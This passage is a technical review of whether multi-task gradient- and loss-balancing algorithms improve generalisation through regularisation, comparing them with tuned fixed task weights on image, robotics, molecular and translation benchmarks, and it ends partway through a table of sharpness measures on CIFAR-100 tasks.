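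These results are weaker evidence about overfitting than the image results, because the robot is tested on the same tasks it trains on. Adding weight decay to equal task weighting raised the average success rate, but the confidence intervals overlapped. Equal task weighting may have done well more because training was stable than because of regularisation.

### CelebA without regularisation

Equal test scores do not show that the algorithms themselves regularise. To test this directly, Kurin and colleagues repeated the CelebA experiment without dropout or weight decay. For comparison, they trained networks with equal task weights and weight decay of 0.0001 or 0.002.

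Without regularisation, validation accuracy with equal weights peaked early and then fell. With the balancing algorithms it peaked later, and the curves resembled those of equal weights with weight decay. The algorithms' training losses also fell more slowly, and their validation losses kept falling for longer. MGDA's curve looked like that of an over-regularised network.

The peaks, however, were about equally high, so stopping equal-weight training at its own early peak was enough to match the algorithms. Equal weights with both dropout and weight decay did better still. In a separate check with 20 runs, this combination raised the average accuracy of equal weights and reduced the variation between runs.

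A later peak of the same height is only weak evidence of regularisation. An algorithm that only halved the length of every training step would need about twice as many passes to reach any given training loss, so its validation accuracy would peak about twice as late and just as high. Smaller steps may explain some of the algorithms' delay. MGDA and IMTL, for instance, used half the learning rate of the other methods on CelebA. Plotting validation accuracy against training loss, instead of against passes, would show whether an algorithm generalises better or only learns more slowly.

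The delay can still make an algorithm look better in a benchmark. If every method trains for the same number of passes without early stopping, the model trained with equal weights will have been overfitting for longer by the end. Its final score will be lower even if its best score was just as good.

Dropout and weight decay raised the best validation accuracy of every method, so no algorithm made explicit regularisation unnecessary. Not every balancing algorithm delays overfitting. In Kirchdorfer and colleagues' CelebA experiments, two loss-balancing methods overfitted much sooner than equal weights. One was IMTL-L, the loss-balancing half of IMTL. The full IMTL overfitted later than equal weights in the experiment without regularisation, so the delay probably comes from its gradient-balancing half.

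### How far training stops from the optimum

In the same unregularised runs, Kurin and colleagues measured the length of the summed task gradient in the encoder every 100 updates. Training with equal weights should bring this length close to zero. For about the first 15 passes through the data, most algorithms had gradients similar in length to those of equal weights, or shorter. After that, their gradients stayed longer. MGDA and IMTL, which stop short of the training optimum, had the longest gradients and ended with higher training losses.

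The measurement partly duplicates the training losses, because each gradient comes from a single batch, and a network that fits nearly all its training data has a small gradient on every batch. The increase was smaller for PCGrad, GradDrop and random weighting, and it may only mean that their noise keeps the network moving around the optimum.

Incomplete training also doesn't predict test accuracy. In the regularised experiment, IMTL scored 90.93 per cent and MGDA 90.22, compared with 90.90 for equal weights. If incomplete training acts as regularisation here, it gave IMTL no measurable benefit and probably over-regularised MGDA.

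### The tuned weight decay

An algorithm that already regularises should need less weight decay than equal weights. The values that gave the best validation results were:

| Method | CelebA | Cityscapes | Meta-World, 10 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.0003 |
| PCGrad | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |
| IMTL | 0.001 | 0.00001 | crashed |
| GradDrop | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.0001 |
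| Random weights | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.0003 |
| MGDA | 0.0001 | 0 | 0 |

Kurin and colleagues see this pattern as support for their hypothesis. It fits GradDrop and MGDA on all three benchmarks, but PCGrad and IMTL needed as much weight decay as equal weights did on both image datasets.

The size of the loss may explain some of the differences. Equal weighting adds up the 40 losses on CelebA, whereas the weights in MGDA and random weighting sum to 1. Their combined loss is therefore about a fortieth as large, which makes the same weight decay about 40 times as strong relative to the loss. A penalty of 0.0001 with random weights would therefore correspond to 0.004 with equal weights, more than the 0.001 that equal weighting received. GradDrop's average update is about as large as that of the plain sum, so its lower weight decay is better evidence of regularisation. Any regularisation it provides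 is probably similar to dropout, since random masking seems to account for its effect on CelebA.

Kurin and colleagues note that limited computing power restricted their grid searches, so some methods might improve with more tuning. They also note that equal weights may do worse in settings they did not try, and they left out several newer algorithms.

### Two similar tasks

Gama and Grassi covered more algorithms and chose harder problems. They tuned 16 methods, including equal weighting, and measured the average percentage change in performance relative to single-task networks. A score of −10 means the joint network performed 10 per cent worse on average than the single-task networks.

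They argue that some popular benchmarks can hardly reveal a difference between equal weights and balancing algorithms. When a network classifies two overlapping digits, both tasks have the same loss, the same kind of head and equally difficult labels, so their gradients should be about equally long. Let $A$ be that length and $p$ the inner product of the two gradients. The squared length of their weighted average is

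$$\lVert w\,g_1+(1-w)\,g_2\rVert^2=A^2-2w(1-w)(A^2-p),$$

which is smallest at $w=\tfrac12$ however strongly the gradients conflict. MGDA therefore chooses equal weights. Gama and Grassi prove the same for CAGrad, IMTL's gradient-balancing half and Nash-MTL, which treats the update as the outcome of a bargain between the tasks. CAGrad's step is longer than that of equal weights by a factor of $1+c$, but has the same direction.

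The experiments agreed with the proofs. The algorithms' weights stayed near one half on two-digit classification, except for those of FAMO, which is designed to make all the losses fall at a similar rate. The weights also stayed near one half when the task was to reconstruct both digits. On that task, the joint networks were about 20 per cent worse than separate ones, and no algorithm improved much on equal weights. A tie on standard Multi-MNIST is therefore expected whether or not balancing algorithms regularise.

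### Harder mixtures

Gama and Grassi made the tasks less alike by training the network to classify one digit and reconstruct the other. They used this problem to select eight algorithms for further tests. The table shows five of them.

| Method | Classify one digit, reconstruct the other | Cityscapes, 3 tasks and 19 classes | QM9, 11 properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | −9.0 | −5.3 | −135.7 |
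| CAGrad | −2.1 | −3.1 | −70.1 |
| IMTL | −2.2 | +0.6 | crashed |
| EDM | −2.3 | +0.2 | −95.4 |
| FAMO | −2.7 | −0.1 | −56.9 |
| Nash-MTL | −3.1 | −0.1 | −53.6 |

EDM is a gradient-balancing algorithm that steps in a direction at the same angle to every task's gradient.

Part of the disagreement with Kurin and colleagues comes from the choice of algorithms. On the digit problem, PCGrad scored −8.2, barely better than equal weights, while GradDrop and both versions of random weighting did worse. MGDA reached −6.4. Of the algorithms in the earlier study, only IMTL improved greatly on equal weights.

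On the digit problem, Gama and Grassi tried dropout rates from 0 to 0.5, and zero was best for equal weights and for every algorithm, so more dropout would not have closed the gap. All the methods also used the training pass with the best validation score, which gave equal weights the benefit of early stopping.

CAGrad's gain over equal weights came from reconstruction. With equal weights, the network was 1.0 per cent worse than a single-task network at classification and 16.9 per cent worse at reconstruction. With CAGrad, it was 1.7 per cent worse at classification and 2.6 per cent worse at reconstruction. This trade-off suggests that classification had dominated the shared encoder under equal weights.

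On Cityscapes, Gama and Grassi began with the two-task set-up of Kurin and colleagues and confirmed that IMTL had no real advantage there. They then made the problem harder one step at a time. Replacing ResNet-50 with the smaller ResNet-18 changed little. IMTL began to do better when they added a third task, separating individual objects, and its lead grew considerably when they increased the number of pixel classes from 7 to 19.

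On this final version, the best weight decay was 0.0001 for both equal weights and IMTL. If IMTL worked by regularising, one might have expected it to need less weight decay. But 0.0001 was the largest value tried, so a stronger penalty might still have helped equal weights. The results on individual tasks again show a change of emphasis between tasks. Compared with single-task networks, the overlap score for pixel labels fell by 16.8 per cent with equal weights and by 2.8 per cent with IMTL. Equal weights did better at separating objects, with a gain of 3.5 per cent against 1.2 per cent for IMTL. If the network trained with equal weights had simply overfitted more, it should not have done better on one of the three tasks.

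QM9 contains about 130,000 small molecules, and the tasks are to predict 11 of their chemical properties. Gama and Grassi used no regularisation on it, because regularisation had not significantly improved the results with equal weights. Averaged over the properties, equal weights gave errors about 2.4 times those of single-task networks, and Nash-MTL gave errors about 1.5 times as large. A few properties with very large errors strongly affect these averages, but the medians are in the same order, at −61.6 per cent for equal weights and −21.4 per cent for Nash-MTL. Auto-Lambda, which also adjusts task weights during training, did worse than equal weights, scoring −186.9.

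On QM9, every method did much worse than separate networks trained without explicit regularisation. Joint training seems to have kept the network from learning some properties well, and more regularisation would be unlikely to fix that. Training losses would show whether the algorithms fitted these properties better, but the study compares only test results.

### A measure of interference

Gama and Grassi attribute the size of the algorithms' lead to how much the tasks interfere with each other. They measured the average cosine similarity between each task's gradient and the mean task gradient. It was about 0.7 on the problems where equal weights matched the algorithms, 0.45 on the three-task versions of Cityscapes and 0.3 on QM9.

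This measure depends heavily on the number of tasks. If $K$ gradients have equal lengths and are perpendicular, so that the tasks neither help nor hinder one another, each has a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt K$ with the average, which is 0.71 for two tasks, 0.58 for three and 0.30 for eleven. Unequal lengths lower the value further, to 0.47 for three perpendicular gradients with lengths in the ratio 1:1:4.

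The reported values are therefore close to what perpendicular gradients would produce, so they are not evidence that the tasks oppose one another. Equal weighting is more likely to neglect some tasks when there are many of them or when their gradients differ greatly in length.

### Weights copied from the algorithms

If neglect is the problem, better fixed weights should solve it. Gama and Grassi tested this by smoothing the average values of the weights an algorithm had used over the passes, then training a new network with the final values as fixed weights.

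| Problem | Equal weights | Copied fixed weights | Algorithm that supplied them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify one digit, reconstruct the other | −8.95 | −3.25 | −2.14 (CAGrad) |
| Cityscapes, 3 tasks and 19 classes | −5.31 | +0.15 | +0.25 (EDM) |
| QM9 | −135.7 | −53.7 | −53.6 (Nash-MTL) |

The copied weights recovered about 84 per cent of CAGrad's improvement on the digit problem and practically all of the improvement on the other two. These results are stronger than those from the similar GradNorm control.

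The QM9 figure needs some caution. Weights taken from Nash-MTL at its best learning rate gave unstable results, ranging from about −50 to −95 per cent. Gama and Grassi instead used weights from a run with a learning rate ten times lower. Fixed weights can match Nash-MTL on this problem, but copying weights from a Nash-MTL run isn't a reliable way to get the right ones.

Fixed weights reproduce most of the gains from balancing algorithms, even though they add neither the extra halting points nor the noise that were supposed to make those algorithms regularise. Incomplete optimisation and random weights therefore cannot be the main cause of the gains.

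The average weights could still reduce overfitting, for instance if a task that overfits early gets a low weight. That seems unlikely on the digit problem, where dropout did not help, or on QM9, where regularisation made no significant difference. On Cityscapes, however, the algorithms' weights may have both corrected the neglect of pixel labels and limited overfitting on another task.

Gama and Grassi found that the algorithms' average weights settled as training went on, which helps explain why constant weights work so well. Using those averages as constants still requires running the balancing algorithm first, which saves no computation unless the weights can be reused. So a balancing algorithm may be useful as a quick way to find good weights, even if changing them during training contributes little.

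### Tuned weights and model size

Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi (2023), in *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale*, searched for good fixed weights directly. They also compared joint networks with single-task ones, which bears on the older claim that joint training regularises. They tuned the learning rate, weight decay and training length for the single-task networks and reused those settings for joint training, which gave the single-task baseline an advantage.

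Their experiments included multi-domain problems, in which the task stays the same but the images come from different sources. In one, a network learned to recognise ten kinds of object from 50,000 images in the CIFAR-10 collection and 5,000 in STL-10. Joint training often gave higher test accuracy than training on one collection, but lower training accuracy. Royer and colleagues conclude that joint training mainly improves generalisation, and that choosing the weights is a form of regularisation. They compare it to data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images.

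The lower training accuracy rules out better optimisation as the main cause. The cause could still be less overfitting or more information, because CIFAR-10 adds new labelled photographs of the same objects. The weights also determine how often the network processes each image. Every network processed 1.5 million images during training, counting repeats. A network trained on STL-10 alone processed each of its 5,000 images about 300 times, while one that drew 30 per cent of its images from STL-10 processed each about 90 times, which gave it less opportunity to memorise them.

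Joint training improved relative to single-task training as networks grew. For some pairs of image sources in DomainNet, a collection of photographs, paintings, sketches and other pictures, joint training hurt small networks but helped large ones. This pattern fits regularisation, since larger networks usually have more capacity to overfit. It fits equally well with reduced competition for capacity, because a small encoder may not have room for all the features that the two sources require.

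The best weights were rarely equal, even on Taskonomy, a dataset of indoor scenes, where training and testing used the same average error. Equal weights would have been optimal there if training had reached the lowest possible loss and training error had predicted test error perfectly. Some unequal weights did better, so they must have improved either optimisation or generalisation. The ranking of the weights changed little with network size, so a search on a small network can guide the choice for a large one.

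When there were many tasks, Royer and colleagues used population-based training to search for task weights. They trained 12 networks at once with different task weights and compared them on held-out data every few passes. They then replaced the worst networks with copies of the best, altering the task weights slightly. This produced a schedule of task weights, which they used to train a final network. Training with only the final weights usually did slightly worse than using the whole schedule, so changing the weights during training may help slightly. The procedure takes roughly nine times as much compute as one ordinary run.

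The table shows average accuracy on the six image sources in DomainNet.

| Method | ResNet-26, quarter width | ResNet-26, full width | ResNet-50, quarter width | ResNet-50, full width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 46.78 | 48.83 | 49.69 | 51.53 |
| Weights from the search | 48.01 | 49.27 | 50.69 | 51.83 |
| Uncertainty weighting | 45.12 | 46.96 | 40.51 | 42.90 |
| CAGrad | 42.82 | 44.91 | 39.82 | 41.90 |

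The search improved on equal weights in every network, by about 1 point at quarter width and 0.3 to 0.4 at full width. The smaller gain in wider networks agrees with the theory that task weights matter less when a network can fit all its training data.

The poor results of the balancing algorithms are probably weak evidence about regularisation. Royer and colleagues note that these algorithms were not designed for multi-domain problems. Something in the training set-up may also not have suited them, since both algorithms in the table were less accurate with ResNet-50 than with ResNet-26, while equal weights were more accurate.

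On CelebA, with the 40 attributes in eight groups, the methods scored almost the same. In a network with six layers at full width, equal weights scored 91.23 per cent, CAGrad and GradDrop 91.27, and the best search 91.28. These networks used weight decay and data augmentation. The results agree with those of Kurin and colleagues, but Royer and colleagues question whether CelebA is a good enough benchmark to tell the methods apart, so the near-tie is weak evidence that they are equally good in general.

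### Comparisons from 2026

Recent papers differ in how far they address these criticisms. In *Multi-Task Learning for Heterogeneous Prediction from Video Game State with Transfer Learning*, Peché, Tsishurou and colleagues (2026) compared methods including equal weights, random weights, FAMO and PCGrad under the same training protocol, using ten prediction tasks from 2.19 million online tank battles. By contrast, *Feed m Birds with One Scone* still starts from the premise that gradient balancing performs better.

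*Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation* (Celik, Raimundo and Valera, 2026) revives the idea that random task weights regularise. Its algorithm, MOSEL, draws new task weights for every batch and gives them to the network's later layers as an extra input. The earlier layers do not receive the weights, so they have to produce features that work for many combinations of them. For two tasks that share some features, the paper proves that a suitable distribution of weights makes the earlier layers learn shared features faster than features that only one task uses. The proof relies on a simplified model of early training, in which each step multiplies the strength of a feature.

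A small example shows how much of this effect could come from the randomness. Suppose there are two tasks whose weights add up to 1, and each step multiplies a feature's strength by 1 plus the total weight of the tasks that use it. A shared feature then doubles at every step. With equal weights, a feature that only one task uses grows by a factor of 1.5. If that task's weight is instead 0 or 1 with equal probability, the feature doubles on about half the steps and stays the same on the others, so its growth per step has a geometric mean of $\sqrt2\approx1.41$. Random weights widen the difference between shared and single-task features, but in this example joint training with equal weights already produces most of it.

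In experiments on pairs of overlapping digits or items of clothing, MOSEL came closer than equal weights and most balancing algorithms to the lowest error on both tasks at once. It took about as long to train as equal weights. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of random weights, because MOSEL also adds a layer to the network and trains its two parts at different learning rates. It also produces a range of solutions, one for each setting of the weights, so it has more chances to come close to the lowest errors than a network trained with equal weights, which produces only one solution.

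## The translation experiment with one data-poor language

In most image benchmarks, every photograph has labels for all the tasks, so the tasks have similar amounts of data. In translation, each language has its own sentences, and one language can have far fewer than another. Xin and colleagues used such an imbalance to test whether balancing algorithms prevent overfitting on a task with little data. The algorithms did worse than a fixed setting that sampled that task less often.

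### Three pairs of languages

Xin and colleagues trained networks to translate English into French and a second language (Chinese, German or Romanian). They chose a small transformer so that the two languages would compete for capacity and the algorithms would have a problem to solve. They tested MGDA, GradNorm, PCGrad, the gradient-balancing half of IMTL and two versions of random loss weighting. All the networks used a dropout rate of 0.1.

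Fixed weights took the form of sampling rates. A weight of 0.3 on Romanian, for example, means that on average 30 per cent of the sentence pairs in a batch are Romanian. For each pair of languages, Xin and colleagues tried nine sampling rates with six learning rates each. If their batch size of 1,024 counts sentence pairs, a full training run with equal sampling uses each example about this many times:

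| Second language | Training examples | Uses of each example | Uses of each French example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 25,986,436 | 10 | 7 |
| German | 4,548,885 | 45 | 5 |
| Romanian | 610,320 | 333 | 5 |

With Chinese, the networks hardly overfitted. Test losses followed training losses closely, and the last training step was often the best one. The algorithms only reached points on the Pareto front that fixed weights also reached. This is evidence that the algorithms don't optimise better than fixed weights, but it can't show whether they regularise, because there was almost no overfitting to reduce. The results with German were similar.

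Larger networks did move the front. Computing a separate gradient for each task slowed training from about 12 steps per second to 5. A network with four times as many layers and fixed task weights trained slightly faster than the small network with MGDA, and it reached lower test losses on both languages.

### Romanian and French

French has 40,853,298 training examples, so with equal sampling a network sees each Romanian example about 67 times as often as each French one. With rates of 0.3 for Romanian and 0.7 for French, the ratio falls to

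$$\frac{0.3/610{,}320}{0.7/40{,}853{,}298}\approx 29,$$

and a full run uses each Romanian example about 200 times instead of 333.

The training losses again showed a trade-off between the languages, with each algorithm at some point along it. The trade-off disappeared on test data. Networks with sampling rates close to 0.3 and 0.7 did best on both languages at once, and only fixed weights produced them. The algorithms stayed near equal weights and generalised significantly worse. Fixed weights also scored clearly higher on BLEU, a measure of translation quality.

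Xin and colleagues do not say explicitly which language has the rate of 0.3, but it is probably Romanian, because they list Romanian before French. This also fits their view that the outcome depends on regularising Romanian, since a rate of 0.7 would repeat the Romanian examples even more often than equal sampling does.

The Romanian losses fit the pattern of overfitting well. Training losses ranged from about 0.2 to 0.8, while test losses were all between about 1.8 and 1.95. These figures exaggerate the gap somewhat, because the training losses come from the final step and the test losses from the step with the best average validation loss. Sampling Romanian less often raised its training loss but lowered its test loss.

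Early stopping did not remove the problem, because it ends training on both languages at the same step. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Upsample or Upweight?*, had the same difficulty with their own networks for French and Romanian. When they sampled Romanian heavily, the networks began to overfit it before they had converged on French, so no single stopping point suited both languages.

Fixed weights had one advantage in this comparison, because they had 54 attempts per language pair while most of the algorithms had six, and the plots show the best results on test data. But the extra attempts alone are unlikely to explain why the best networks all had similar sampling rates.

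### Two readings of the same result

Xin and colleagues argue that test performance in this experiment depends mainly on how strongly training regularises Romanian. They conclude that their results cast doubt on whether the algorithms can regularise effectively. Kurin and colleagues instead cite the study as "complementary support" for a link between balancing algorithms and regularisation, because it shows that tuning fixed weights improves generalisation.

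The study supports only part of Kurin and colleagues' argument. It shows that task weights can limit overfitting, but the algorithms did not find the weights that do so. An algorithm could still overfit slightly less than equal weights, which is the comparison the balancing claim makes, even if it did worse than the best fixed weights. But the algorithms' own weights were nearly equal, so any such benefit would have to come from noise or incomplete training, and it was too small for them to match the best fixed weights.

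The algorithms' rules help explain why they did not find the better setting. Suppose the network has nearly memorised Romanian, so that the Romanian gradient is half as long as the French one and perpendicular to it. MGDA gives Romanian a weight of 0.8, and IMTL gives it 0.67. PCGrad leaves the weights equal, but if the gradients conflicted it would add more weight to Romanian than to French. None of these rules uses validation data, and all of them tend to give more weight to a task whose gradient has become short, which is the wrong response when the network is memorising that task. In practice, Xin and colleagues found that the weights barely moved in most runs.

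### Less Romanian or more French

The two sampling rates add up to 1, so training on less Romanian means training on more French. The encoder may learn more about English as a result, and Romanian translation would then benefit from that extra information as well as from less overfitting.

In *On the Pareto Front of Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2023) trained networks to translate English into Chinese and a second language with plentiful data, using either 10 million Chinese examples or 260,000. With 10 million, the test results for Chinese kept improving as its share of the batch rose from 10 to 90 per cent. With 260,000, they improved up to about 20 per cent and then gradually got worse. The second language lost the same share of the batch in both cases, so that loss alone cannot explain why the Chinese results got worse with 260,000 examples. It may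 still contribute, because a language with little data probably depends more on what the encoder learns from the other language.

Chen and colleagues summarise their results in a formula for the test loss of a language with sampling rate $p$ and $D$ million training examples:

$$(0.07\,p)^{-0.20}+\left(D^{-0.33}-0.50\right)(1.18\,p)^{1.21}+M .$$

The first term falls as the language gets a larger share of the network's capacity. The second represents overfitting, and $M$ is a constant for each language. At $D=10$ the overfitting term almost vanishes, so more sampling always helps. The formula gives a best sampling rate of 0.34 at $D=0.26$ and 0.47 for a dataset the size of the Romanian one. Xin and colleagues found a lower best rate, perhaps because they trained for about four times as many steps and so repeated the Romanian examples more often.

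Chen and colleagues also tested PCGrad on German, with 4.6 million examples, and Hindi, with 260,000. The test loss on Hindi was 3.18 with PCGrad, 3.20 with sampling in proportion to dataset size, and 2.52 with sampling rates chosen by the formula. Proportional sampling gives Hindi only about 5 per cent of each batch, so the model was trained too little on Hindi, and PCGrad did not correct that either.

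### Sampling a task less or weighting it less

The fixed weights in this experiment changed how often Romanian was sampled, whereas balancing algorithms change the weights on losses or gradients. Sampling Romanian less often is not quite the same as multiplying its loss by a smaller number. If the two have different effects, that difference could explain part of the contrast between fixed weights and algorithms.

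Li and colleagues prove that sampling and weighting are equivalent when every step uses all the training data. With small batches, the average gradient is still the same, but weighting makes it noisier. Suppose task $i$ supplies a fraction $q_i$ of the examples and its loss weight is set so that its overall influence is $p_i$. If individual gradients are similar in size, their average squared length after weighting is proportional to

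$$\sum_i \frac{p_i^2}{q_i},$$

which is 1 when the sampling rates already match the intended influence. Romanian makes up only 1.5 per cent of the combined Romanian and French data. To give it an influence of 0.3 through weights alone, each Romanian loss would have to count about 20 times. A batch of 1,024 would contain about 15 Romanian examples, instead of 307 with direct sampling, and the sum would be 6.6.

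In their experiments, sampling converged faster than weighting but was more prone to overfitting. Given enough training, the two reached the same validation loss, so they seem to differ mainly in speed. The noisier method did not end with a lower validation loss, which is slight evidence against the idea that gradient noise regularises. *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) likewise found that sampling does better than weighting with stochastic gradients, although the two are statistically equivalent.

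The confound is probably small in Xin and colleagues' comparison. With equal numbers of Romanian and French examples, using loss weights to reduce Romanian's influence to 0.3 gives a sum of only 1.16. A balancing algorithm that chose this weight should have got much of the benefit of the lower sampling rate. One could test this directly by training networks with equal sampling and fixed loss weights of 0.3 and 0.7.

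### Repetition and the best weight

Recent work on language models suggests that the number of repetitions matters more than the weight itself. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, trained more than 2,000 models on mixtures of scarce and abundant text, such as a little German with unlimited English. If the scarce text has $D_{\text{target}}$ tokens and makes up a fraction $h$ of $D_{\text{total}}$ training tokens, the model sees it

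$$r=\frac{h\,D_{\text{total}}}{D_{\text{target}}}$$

times. Sedova and colleagues found that overfitting began at a similar $r$ whether a high weight, a long run or a small dataset had produced it. A weight that is safe for one dataset can therefore be harmful for a smaller one.

The best number of repetitions reached 15 to 20 in these mixtures. Sedova and colleagues contrast this with a common limit of about four for training on a single source, and attribute the difference to a regularising effect of the abundant text. The contrast is weaker than it looks because, in the earlier work behind that limit, repeated text was nearly as good as new text up to about four repetitions, but further repetition still brought meaningful gains up to about 16. The formula used by Sedova and colleagues also counts the abundant text as additional data, which is closer to information transfer than to a restraint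 on memorising.

Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, show what this means for choosing weights when mixing a small collection of Wikipedia articles with a large web crawl. The best share of Wikipedia text fell as training runs got longer. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters, the best mixture in a run one sixteenth as long differed from the full run's best mixture by 0.85, on a scale from 0 to 1. When they also shrank the Wikipedia collection to a sixteenth of its size, which kept the number of repetitions the same, the error was 0.10. Matching the repetitions made the prediction worse for their smallest model, with 30 million parameters, but better for all the larger ones.

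The rate of 0.3 therefore depends on more than the choice of languages. A shorter run or a larger Romanian dataset would probably favour a higher rate, and an algorithm would need to account for repetition or validation loss to find it.

### Stopping each task at its own time

A constant sampling rate can slow overfitting on one task, but a schedule that varies the rate can also stop training on that task while the others continue. In *Order Matters in the Presence of Dataset Imbalance for Multilingual Learning*, Choi, Xin and colleagues (2023) propose training first on the tasks with plentiful data and then on a mixture that includes the small ones, which leaves less time to overfit the small ones.

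Li and colleagues recommend the opposite order, sampling the small languages heavily at first and returning to proportional sampling later. In a test on eight languages, their method matched constant heavy sampling on the small languages and gained 1.5 BLEU points on the large ones. It also did better than training on the large languages first. Both studies limit heavy sampling of the small language to part of the run. Changing weights during training can therefore help against overfitting, if the schedule accounts for which task is short of data.

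Datasets also overfit at different times during fine-tuning, even when they are equally large. In *mSFT*, Koh, Jeon and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models on ten sets of questions with 1,800 examples each. With one model, accuracy peaked after 1.25 passes through the data on a set of algebra problems and after 2.75 on a set of science questions. Their algorithm trains on all the sets until one begins to overfit, returns to the point where accuracy on that set peaked, removes the set and continues with the rest.

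| Method | Average accuracy over six models (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on all sets | 61.9 |
| Mixture ratios based on each set's peak | 62.1 |
| CoBa, which adjusts task weights | 63.1 |
| Removing each set at a peak found in advance | 63.4 |
| mSFT, which searches again after each removal | 63.7 |

Removing each set at its peak helped much more than changing the mixture ratios. Searching again for the best stopping points after a removal added a small further gain, because removing one set shifted those of the others by 0.91 passes on average.

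CoBa, a balancing algorithm, gained 1.2 points over ordinary fine-tuning, which shows that such algorithms can help in this setting. Unlike the algorithms in the translation experiment, it uses validation data. It estimates the slope of each task's validation loss over a recent window of steps (*CoBa*, 2024) and gives less weight to tasks whose validation loss is diverging (*MaZO*, 2025). This is close to early stopping for each task separately, so a reduction in overfitting would be deliberate and not a side effect of balancing gradients.

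These fine-tuning scores are probably somewhat optimistic. Koh and colleagues report the best checkpoint on validation data, and mSFT also uses validation accuracy to decide which sets to remove and when, so it has more opportunities to fit that data. They also observe that mSFT often has a lower training loss than ordinary fine-tuning, and that the loss sometimes drops suddenly after a set is removed. They suggest that removing a set relieves gradient conflict. But the loss is then averaged over fewer sets, so it could drop simply because the removed set was difficult.

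### Sparse learning-rate grids

Small differences between methods are also hard to interpret because researchers often try only a few learning rates, such as 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. Xin and colleagues simulated this on the Chinese and French task with nine grids of three learning rates. The first grid started at 0.001, the second at 0.002, and so on up to 0.009, and each rate within a grid was ten times the previous one. They recorded the best test loss from each grid, then compared the variation across grids with the variation across random seeds at the best setting.

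The standard deviation across grids was 6 to 7 times that across seeds. A luckier choice of grid could therefore easily produce a lead of three seed standard deviations, which would normally look convincing. Using the same grid for every method does not solve this, because the methods' best learning rates may differ, and the grid may include a good value for one method but not for another. Running more seeds does not help either, since it only measures the variation at learning rates already on the grid.

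On CelebA, Xin and colleagues found that the learning rate and weight decay affected test error far more than the choice of algorithm, even with early stopping. The algorithms' ranking also changed with the learning rate. The best test errors were 9.23 per cent with fixed weights, 9.35 with PCGrad and 9.53 with MGDA. Published errors for the fixed-weight baseline alone ranged from 8.71 to 9.99 per cent. Some of the lower published figures resemble validation errors, which in Xin and colleagues' runs were about half a percentage point below the test errors for fixed weights and PCGrad.

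Tuning the task weights mattered as well. On the two-task version of Cityscapes, where pixel labelling has by far the larger loss, most of the best networks were trained with a weight below 0.2 on that task. Fixed weights in this range clearly outperformed the balancing algorithms. Kurin and colleagues had found equal weights competitive on the same two tasks, so a benchmark can still benefit from better weights even when equal weights match the balancing algorithms.

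## Whether sharpness, early stopping or gradient conflict explains the gains

If balancing algorithms regularise by stopping training early or finding flatter minima, they should help the tasks where training stopped earlier or reached flatter minima. Mueller and colleagues measured both effects, along with gradient conflict, and found that none reliably predicted which tasks would improve. Training a network for flatness raises test scores, but that is explicit regularisation, and on most benchmarks much of the balancing algorithms' lead remains.

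### Test accuracy at equal training loss

The most controlled of these experiments uses FashionMNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of clothing in ten classes. Mueller and colleagues split 50,000 training images into two halves and made one half the target task. The baseline network trained only on that half. One joint network also trained on the other half with its correct labels, which amounts to having more data for the same problem. A second joint network also trained on both halves, but with the labels of the non-target half shuffled.

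After every pass through the data, they recorded the training loss and test accuracy on the target task and plotted one against the other. A network that only learns more slowly follows the same curve, so a gap between two curves means that the networks generalise differently.

The correctly labelled images raised test accuracy and the shuffled ones lowered it. Both gaps were already visible when the training loss was more than 1,000 times its final value of about 0.0001, and they lasted until training ended. Mueller and colleagues found the same pattern on CelebA, Cityscapes, GLUE (eight language tasks) and CIFAR-100 (split into 20 tasks, each distinguishing five related classes). On tasks where joint training made a significant difference, the gap often appeared at a training loss of 1 or 0.1.

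The joint networks generally finished with a higher training loss than the single-task networks, so better optimisation can't explain their gains. Incomplete training can't explain the cases where joint training hurt, because the gap opened long before either network converged. The gap also opened too early to fit well with the idea that joint training limits memorisation. Guessing among five classes gives a loss of about 1.6, so a network with a loss of 1 has probably memorised little. This early gap more likely comes from features that the other tasks' data helped the encoder learn.

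The shuffled labels did more harm here than in Caruana's controls, where performance only fell back to about the single-task level. The network was small and the shuffled task had its own images, so that task may have taken up capacity the target task needed. Any regularising effect from the shuffled task was too weak to offset the harm.

### Three measures of a training run

Mueller and colleagues then examined three other properties of training that might explain the gaps. Earlier work had linked all three to generalisation in single-task networks, and lower values are supposed to be better.

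Sharpness is the largest increase in training loss that a small change to the parameters can cause. For a batch $B$ of 128 training examples, it is

$$\max_{|\epsilon_i|\,\le\,\rho|\theta_i|}\; L_B(\theta+\epsilon)-L_B(\theta),$$

averaged over batches. With $\rho=0.001$, each parameter can move by at most 0.1 per cent of its own size. The limit is relative because rescaling the layers of a ReLU network need not change its predictions, so a fixed limit could give two different values of sharpness for the same function.

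Gradient coherence is the average squared distance between each example's gradient and the mean gradient over all examples. Despite the name, a higher value means that the examples' gradients differ more from one another.

The Fisher information trace measures how strongly a network's predictions react to small changes in its parameters. To compute it, one draws a random label for each training input from the network's own predicted probabilities, squares the length of the resulting gradient, and averages these squared lengths over many inputs. In single-task networks, a steep rise in the trace early in training tends to go with worse final test accuracy.

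### Sharper solutions that generalise better

The table shows how joint training changed each quantity on the CIFAR-100 tasks where it significantly affected test accuracy.

| Task | Test accuracy (points) | Sharpness | Gradient coherence | Fisher trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit and vegetables | −8.8 | +0.17 | +790.0 | +8.1 |
| Outdoor scenes | −5.1 | +0.13 | +697.4 | −45.6 |
| Large carnivores | −3.4 | +0.04 | −0.3 | −212.9 |
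| Medium mammals | −2.9 | +0.05 | +10.9 | +30.7 |
| Fish | +3.5 | +0.05 | +10.8 | +19.3 |
| Invertebrates | +3.5 | +0.07 | +1.4 | +19.8 |
| Large herbivores | +3.9 | +0.05 | +11.1 | +49.7 |

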